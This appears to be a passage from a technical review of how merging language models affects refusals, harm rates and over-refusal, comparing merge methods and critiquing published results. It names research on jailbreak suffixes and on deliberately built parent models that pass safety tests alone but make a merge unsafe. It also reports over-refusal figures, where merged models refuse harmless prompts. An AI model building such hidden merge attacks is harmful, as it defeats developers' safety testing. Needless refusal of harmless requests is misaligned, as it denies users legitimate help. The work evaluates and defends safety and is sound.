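In most of these tests, a model receives several hundred harmful requests and a second model judges its answers. The harm rate is the percentage of requests that the first model answers harmfully. A low harm rate can mislead, because a model also gets one if it refuses everything or can no longer write a coherent answer. Some researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

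### Merges in which one parent supplies the refusals

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. They proposed using safety examples when choosing the mixing weights, so that the merge is also optimised for refusal. This is easy to add to a search that already scores candidates on examples, but it doesn't work with a fixed recipe such as an equal average.

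Later results suggest that a bad parent dilutes safety more often than it destroys it. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, tested ordinary merges of three models that descend from the pretrained Llama-3-8B. One was Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the others specialised in mathematics and code. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, their harm rates were 21.5%, 42.0% and 61.3%. These are the harm rates of the merges, in per cent:

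| Method | Instruct + maths | Instruct + code | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| TIES | 35.8 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| Breadcrumbs (drops the largest and smallest changes) | 33.0 | 39.5 | 38.3 |
| Model Stock | 36.0 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| For comparison: mean of the parents | 31.8 | 41.4 | 41.6 |

Eleven of the 12 merges had a higher harm rate than the instruct model, but eight had a lower rate than the average of their parents.

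A merge can also be more harmful than either parent. Ma and colleagues merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with a mathematics model. The two parents had harm rates of 54.8% and 46.0% on HarmBench, and 53.1% and 69.6% on SORRY-Bench. A TIES merge reached 62.0% on HarmBench and 79.8% on SORRY-Bench, and a Breadcrumbs merge reached 63.8% and 70.9%. One possible reason is that the mathematics model gave some harmless answers only because it was poor at answering ordinary requests. Mixing in the instruct model could have restored that ability without adding enough refusals.

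Hu and colleagues' merges of pretrained and instruction-tuned models also had only one parent that had learned to refuse, and the merged models' ToxiGen scores moved towards those of the pretrained models.

### Merges whose parents share a safety-trained base

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that ten pairwise merges of task-specific models built on an aligned Llama 2 still refused almost all plain harmful requests.

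In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues trained five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. The data for each version favoured helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination of two. They then merged the five versions using 13 methods. On SaladBench, a test with 1,817 prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers 8.8% of the time. Its five versions ranged from 7.6% to 10.2%, and the merges from 7.8% to 12.1%. In the same experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the starting model gave unsafe answers 21.9% of the time, and all 13 merges were safer, at 15.6–19.9%.

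This is only partial evidence about untargeted refusals, because some of the five versions had trained on harmlessness data. All five had also trained for a single pass at a very low learning rate, so their weights had probably moved little.

### Does the shared base explain the difference?

Refusals plausibly survive merging because the parent models share a safety-trained base. The experiments with planted shortcuts and memorised articles showed that averaging preserves what all parents have in common and weakens what only one of them has, so parents that all inherited the same refusals should pass them on. For the same reason, merging a broadly misaligned model with a benign one dilutes the misalignment, while merging two misaligned models preserves it.

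Parent models can lose their common ancestor's refusals during fine-tuning. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K's maths problems. Its harm rate on the DirectHarm test rose from 5.0% to 27.8%, although the training data had nothing to do with harmful requests. If several parents have lost refusals in this way, a merge may inherit the loss, so the parents' current refusals matter more to a developer than their ancestor's.

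The comparison between these papers is also uncontrolled, because they used different models, merge partners and harmful requests. Plain requests are an easy test for Llama 2, whose aligned versions complied with none of them, so its merges could have become somewhat less safe and still passed. A better experiment would train the same specialists from a pretrained model and from its safety-trained version, then merge each set separately. For MergeBench, He and colleagues trained specialists from both kinds of model, but one of the five was a safety specialist, so refusal was a target in every merge.

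### Refusal and harm classification in the same merge

A moderation system may need to judge how harmful a request is, as well as refuse harmful requests. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested whether a merge could keep both safety skills.

They made two fully fine-tuned versions of the small instruction-tuned model Gemma-3-1B-IT. One learned to sort medical prompts from the CARES dataset into four levels of harm. The other learned from WildJailbreak to refuse adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. They gave the two versions equal mixing weights in all the merges. The results, in per cent, were:

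| Model | Harm levels classified correctly | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Classification parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The linear average kept 88% of the refusal parent's improvement over Gemma, but only 16% of the classification parent's improvement. A developer who tested only refusals would have missed that most of the classification improvement was lost.

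The merges also refused more harmless prompts, between 19% and 27% compared with 7% for Gemma. The refusal parent already refused 26% of them, so the merges inherited this fault along with its ability to refuse harmful ones.

A parent model had been trained for each skill, so the experiment shows that a merge can lose a parent's main skill, as in the merging collapse that Cao and colleagues described. It doesn't measure general knowledge or other abilities that neither parent was trained for.

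### How a larger task vector can dominate

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the difference in size between the two task vectors. The refusal parent had trained on about 262,000 examples and the classification parent on about 9,000. In every layer, the refusal parent's task vector was four to five times as long as the classification parent's. The vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they weren't simply cancelling each other.

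A linear average halves both vectors, whatever their lengths, so it may not be obvious why the longer one should win. Suppose the classification vector has length 1 and the refusal vector length 4.5, at right angles. The merge lies halfway between the parents, at a distance from each of:

½ · √(1² + 4.5²) ≈ 2.3

That distance is about half the length of the refusal parent's whole update but 2.3 times the length of the classification parent's. Even with equal mixing weights, a merge can therefore disturb one parent much more than the other, relative to the size of each parent's own update.

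TIES gives the longer vector a further advantage, because its trimming and its sign rule both favour large changes. It resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favour of the refusal parent. SLERP was effectively the same as the linear average, because the merging software treated the parents' weights as parallel.

### The rerun with equal data

To separate the effect of size from that of the amount of data, Choudhary and colleagues trained a new refusal parent on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges:

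| Model | Classification: original | Classification: equal data | Refusal: original | Refusal: equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 10.5 | 81.1 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.4 | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 20.0 | 85.3 | 29.2 |

The share of weights that the refusal parent had changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, but classification did not recover. It fell slightly under linear averaging and stayed near zero under TIES, which suggests that the size of the weight changes was not the main cause of the loss.

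Choudhary and colleagues nevertheless read the rerun as causal support for the size explanation, mainly because the DARE with TIES merge now kept more of its classification skill than of its refusal training. That merge is a poor example of such a reversal, because it refused 29.2% of adversarial prompts and answered 92.4% of harmless ones, almost exactly as the original Gemma did. It seems to have lost nearly all of its refusal training while regaining about a quarter of the classification skill.

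The new refusal parent was also worse at refusing, so its smaller changes aren't the only difference. The count of large changes also doesn't measure the task vector's total length, which may have shrunk much less. Choudhary and colleagues suggest a cleaner test for future work, rescaling the original parents' task vectors to the same length before merging. For now, size is a reasonable explanation for why refusal beat classification in the original merges, but not for why classification failed in nearly all of them.

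They also looked for the attention heads each model needs, counting a head as necessary if removing it changes the model's score. In the original linear merge, 82% of the heads that only the refusal parent needed were still necessary, compared with 43% of those that only the classification parent needed. The gap largely disappeared in the rerun, but classification didn't return. This analysis may be partly circular, because a merge that has already stopped classifying has little classification score left to lose.

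### Why the classification score is below chance

Guessing at random among four levels would score about 25% on a balanced test. None of the merges reached that, and the untouched Gemma scored 0.3%. Scores this low mean the models were systematically wrong or didn't give one of the expected answers. Gemma may have replied in ordinary sentences, and the merges may have refused to classify some prompts because the prompts looked harmful.

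The linear average could therefore be much more skilled than its 12.7% accuracy suggests. If it gave a valid answer to only one prompt in six and was right 77% of the time on those, it would score about 12.8%. The reported accuracy can't distinguish this from a model that answered every prompt but had forgotten most of what it knew about harm levels.

The refusal results give some reason to think harm recognition partly survived. The linear merge refused 81% of adversarial prompts and 19% of harmless ones, a gap of 62 points. The refusal parent had the same gap, and Gemma's was 22 points. The merge must have distinguished to some extent between the two kinds of prompt, though this requires only a yes-or-no judgement, not one with four levels. Choudhary and colleagues' conclusion that refusal overwrote recognition is stronger than this evidence supports.

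Answer format affects the other test too. The classification parent refused only 0.8% of adversarial prompts, but it may have answered many of them with a harm level. Such an answer would count as a non-refusal even though it wouldn't help an attacker. Comparing the probabilities each model gives the four harm levels would remove much of the format problem. Probing the merge's internal activations for harm levels would show whether the information was still there.

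### Merging a specialist with a safer model

Averaging a fine-tuned model with its base may restore refusals as well as general abilities. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this limits the loss of safety while improving performance on the new task, without safety data. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) instead mixes the task vector of a medical or financial expert model with that of a safety-trained general model. This made the expert models substantially safer with little or no loss in their own fields.

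Djuhera and colleagues compared full merging with the safety-trained model against their own method, SafeMERGE, which merges only some layers. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then the harm rate on DirectHarm, in per cent:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on GSM8K | Full merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
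| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

The full merge removed more than half of the added harm in every case, but on Qwen-2.5 it also lost half of the improvement in mathematics. SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the improvement or slightly increased it. On three of the four models, it also reduced the harm rate to below its level before fine-tuning.

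Preservation alone can't explain that last result, because SafeMERGE adds safety training as well as recovering what was lost. It uses a second LoRA adapter that Djuhera and colleagues trained on up to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The full merge can only draw on the original model's refusals.

### How SafeMERGE chooses layers

For each layer, the method first computes the difference V between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its pretrained version. V represents what instruction and safety training changed. The method then measures how closely the fine-tuning update ΔW follows the directions in V:

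ρ = cos(ΔW, C·ΔW), where C = V·Vᵀ / ‖V‖

Multiplying by C strengthens the parts of the update that use the same directions as V and weakens the rest. If the update already lies in those directions, the multiplication barely changes its direction, so ρ is high. When ρ falls below a threshold τ, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces the layer's update with a weighted average of that update and the safety adapter's. It merged 28 to 34 adapter layers per model and left the others unchanged.

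Djuhera and colleagues interpret a low ρ as a sign that an update has become orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction. The formula can detect an orthogonal update but not an opposed one, because replacing ΔW with −ΔW reverses both vectors in the cosine and leaves ρ the same. An update that exactly undid the safety training (ΔW = −V) would get the same high score as one that repeated it, and SafeMERGE would leave both unchanged.

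The method still lowered harm rates in these experiments, so ordinary fine-tuning may seldom reverse safety training so neatly. Most of the benefit may also come from the safety adapter, whichever layers receive it. In line with this, raising the threshold merged more layers, improved safety and lowered task accuracy.

Djuhera and colleagues argue that their choice of layers matters because choosing layers by the size of their updates did much worse, reducing Llama-3.1's GSM8K accuracy to 42.1%, with a harm rate of 17.4%. But the model scored 73.8% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, which suggests that something went wrong in that merge. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a better comparison.

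### What SafeMERGE costs in usefulness

Scores for general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction following (IFEval) stayed within half a point of the original models'. The MMLU result can't show whether Llama-2-7B-Chat lost knowledge, because the model scored 23.6% before fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The usefulness tests include no harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They therefore can't detect over-refusal, the most likely side effect of an adapter trained on safe answers.

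Making a model safer can greatly reduce its accuracy on the task it was fine-tuned for. RESTA, an alternative to SafeMERGE, subtracts the task vector of an unsafe model from the fine-tuned one. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on biomedical questions, RESTA lowered its harm rate from 12.5% to 5.8%, while SafeMERGE lowered it to 8.1%. But RESTA also reduced accuracy on those questions from 72.6% to 57.1%, close to the original model's 55.2%. SafeMERGE kept accuracy at 72.2%.

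### LED-Merging and the weights that parents share

Ma and colleagues' method works on individual weights and is meant to keep the changes that support refusals from conflicting with those that support mathematics or code. It is named for its three steps: location, election and disjoint merging.

- Location scores every weight by multiplying it by its gradient on examples of one skill and taking the size of the result. A high score means that a small proportional change to the weight would strongly affect the model's error. The method scores both the parent and the base.
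- Election keeps the weights that score highly in both models.
- Disjoint merging removes any weight that more than one parent has elected, and returns it to its value in the base.

Suppose the method elects weights 2, 3, 5 and 7 for safety, and weights 1, 3, 7 and 9 for mathematics. The merged model takes weights 2 and 5 from the safety parent and weights 1 and 9 from the mathematics parent. Weights 3 and 7, which were elected for both, return to their base-model values, as do all the weights elected for neither. The procedure requires no training, but it does need examples and backpropagation.

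On Llama 3, LED-Merging's merge of all three parents had harm rates of 20.8% on HarmBench and 10.4% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 21.5% and 18.7% for the instruct model. Model Stock, which gives safety no special treatment, had rates of 23.3% and 17.8%. It also matched LED-Merging in mathematics and did slightly better on one of the two coding tests. An ordinary merge that stays near its base may therefore provide much of the benefit on this model.

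According to the paper's abstract, LED-Merging preserves 95% of usefulness, for example scoring 52.4% on GSM8K. The instruct model scored 81.1% and the mathematics parent model 79.0%, so the merged model kept only about two-thirds of either score.

The cost is clearest on Mistral, where Ma and colleagues ran the method with and without its last step:

| Model | HarmBench harm rate | GSM8K | MATH (harder problems) |
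|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.8 | 50.2 | 9.7 |
| Mathematics parent | 46.0 | 75.4 | 27.3 |
| LED-Merging without the disjoint step | 63.0 | 72.9 | 23.2 |
| LED-Merging | 16.0 | 50.3 | 14.2 |

Removing the shared weights made the merged model much safer but erased almost all of the mathematics parent's advantage on GSM8K and about three-quarters of its advantage on MATH. Other settings changed the trade-off between safety and mathematical ability but did not remove it. Within the reported range, the setting with the best GSM8K score, 53.7%, had a harm rate above 25%.

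The merged model's harm rate of 16% also needs an explanation, because its parents' rates were 46% and 55%. Ma and colleagues warn that some rival merges appeared safe only because they had stopped following instructions, and exclude those results. The same concern applies to their own merge to some degree. Its GSM8K score shows that it could still solve maths problems, but a test of ordinary conversation would show whether it refused harmful requests or answered them badly.

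### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang and colleagues compared merging with training on a mixture of all the preference data as ways to make one model helpful, honest and harmless. Safety was an explicit aim of both methods. *ReasonAny* (2026) has a similar design, merging a safety-tuned Qwen model with a reasoning model. Such experiments show whether a merge can combine safety with other skills, but not how merging affects refusals when safety isn't one of its aims.

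Yang and colleagues' own method, RESM, builds on TSV-Merge, which keeps only the strongest directions in each parent's update. RESM also weights each parent in each layer, based on the parent's unusually large changes. They describe this weighting as a way to suppress noise, but the printed formula gives the most weight to the parent with the most such changes, which is the opposite of what their appendix describes. That could worsen the kind of imbalance seen in the merge of refusal with classification.

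The rule for how many directions to keep also looks less adaptive than intended. It keeps a fraction 0.2 + 0.6Ω of them, where Ω is the proportion of weights that fine-tuning changed by less than 0.1. Since it rarely changes a weight by more than a few thousandths, Ω should be almost exactly 1, and the rule should keep about 80% of directions in every layer.

These are the results for Llama 3. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a higher score means fewer needless refusals. Honesty is the share of answers without hallucinations:

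| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | OR-Bench | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.8 | 27.0 | 58.8 | 53.5 |
| Trained on the best data mixture | 7.9 | 50.1 | 60.4 | 55.6 |
| Linear average | 8.3 | 41.5 | 59.6 | 57.8 |
| DELLA with TIES | 12.1 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 54.0 |
| RESM | 10.1 | 69.3 | 59.6 | 58.2 |

DELLA is a variant of DARE that takes the size of each change into account when dropping changes at random.

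Yang and colleagues report that RESM improved harmlessness by 34.7%. They calculate harmlessness as the average of the safety score and the score on OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals, and the whole improvement came from OR-Bench. RESM's unsafe answers rose by 1.2 points, a change small enough to be sampling error. In the merge that used DELLA and TIES, unsafe answers rose by more than a third, yet the harmlessness score improved by 33.7%. Fewer needless refusals make a model more useful, but someone who read only the combined score would think this merge had become safer.

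The same score supports the paper's conclusion that merging beats mixing data. RESM's overall gain was 15.0%, compared with 10.2% for the best data mixture, and about three-quarters of RESM's gain came from harmlessness. The mixture gave fewer unsafe answers and was slightly more helpful, while RESM was more honest and refused fewer harmless requests. Which is better depends on how a developer weighs those differences. Neither method visibly reduced usefulness.

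### Whether the parents' safety tests carry over

If every parent passes a safety test, a developer has some reason to expect the merge to pass, especially if the parents share a recent base and have changed little since. But the parents' results don't show that the merge is safe, even when the parents are closely related. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three successive rounds, and the resulting checkpoints gave unsafe answers 9.1%, 9.5% and 9.4% of the time. When they merged checkpoints across the rounds, 12 of 13 methods produced a model that gave unsafe answers more than 10% of the time, and the rate with DARE reached 14.2%.

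An auditor with a 10% limit would have approved all three checkpoints and rejected all but one of the merges. The DARE merge also answered 86% of OR-Bench's harmless requests, more than any checkpoint, so it had become more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests. If the merges combined the checkpoints themselves, one possible cause is that later checkpoints contain the changes from earlier rounds, so adding their task vectors would count those changes more than once.

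The Mistral merges failed in a similar way, with higher harm rates than either parent. But a merge can also be safer than a parent that failed the test. The code model had a harm rate of 61.3%, while its Model Stock merge with Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a rate of only 17.3%. Testing one model on its own therefore can't show how its changes will combine with another's.

Safety tests of the parents alone aren't enough to apply Song and Zheng's bound on an averaged model's loss, because they don't measure how sharply the loss on refusals can curve between the parents. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning models follow instructions better, warns of "capability or safety drift", including new jailbreak risks. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can also deliberately build a parent that passes safety tests on its own but makes the merged model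 unsafe.

The merged model therefore needs its own tests, covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and any finer safety skill its users depend on. With only 100 prompts, a rise in unsafe answers from 9% to 14% means about five more unsafe answers, which could easily be chance. A developer would need to give each model about 640 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level.
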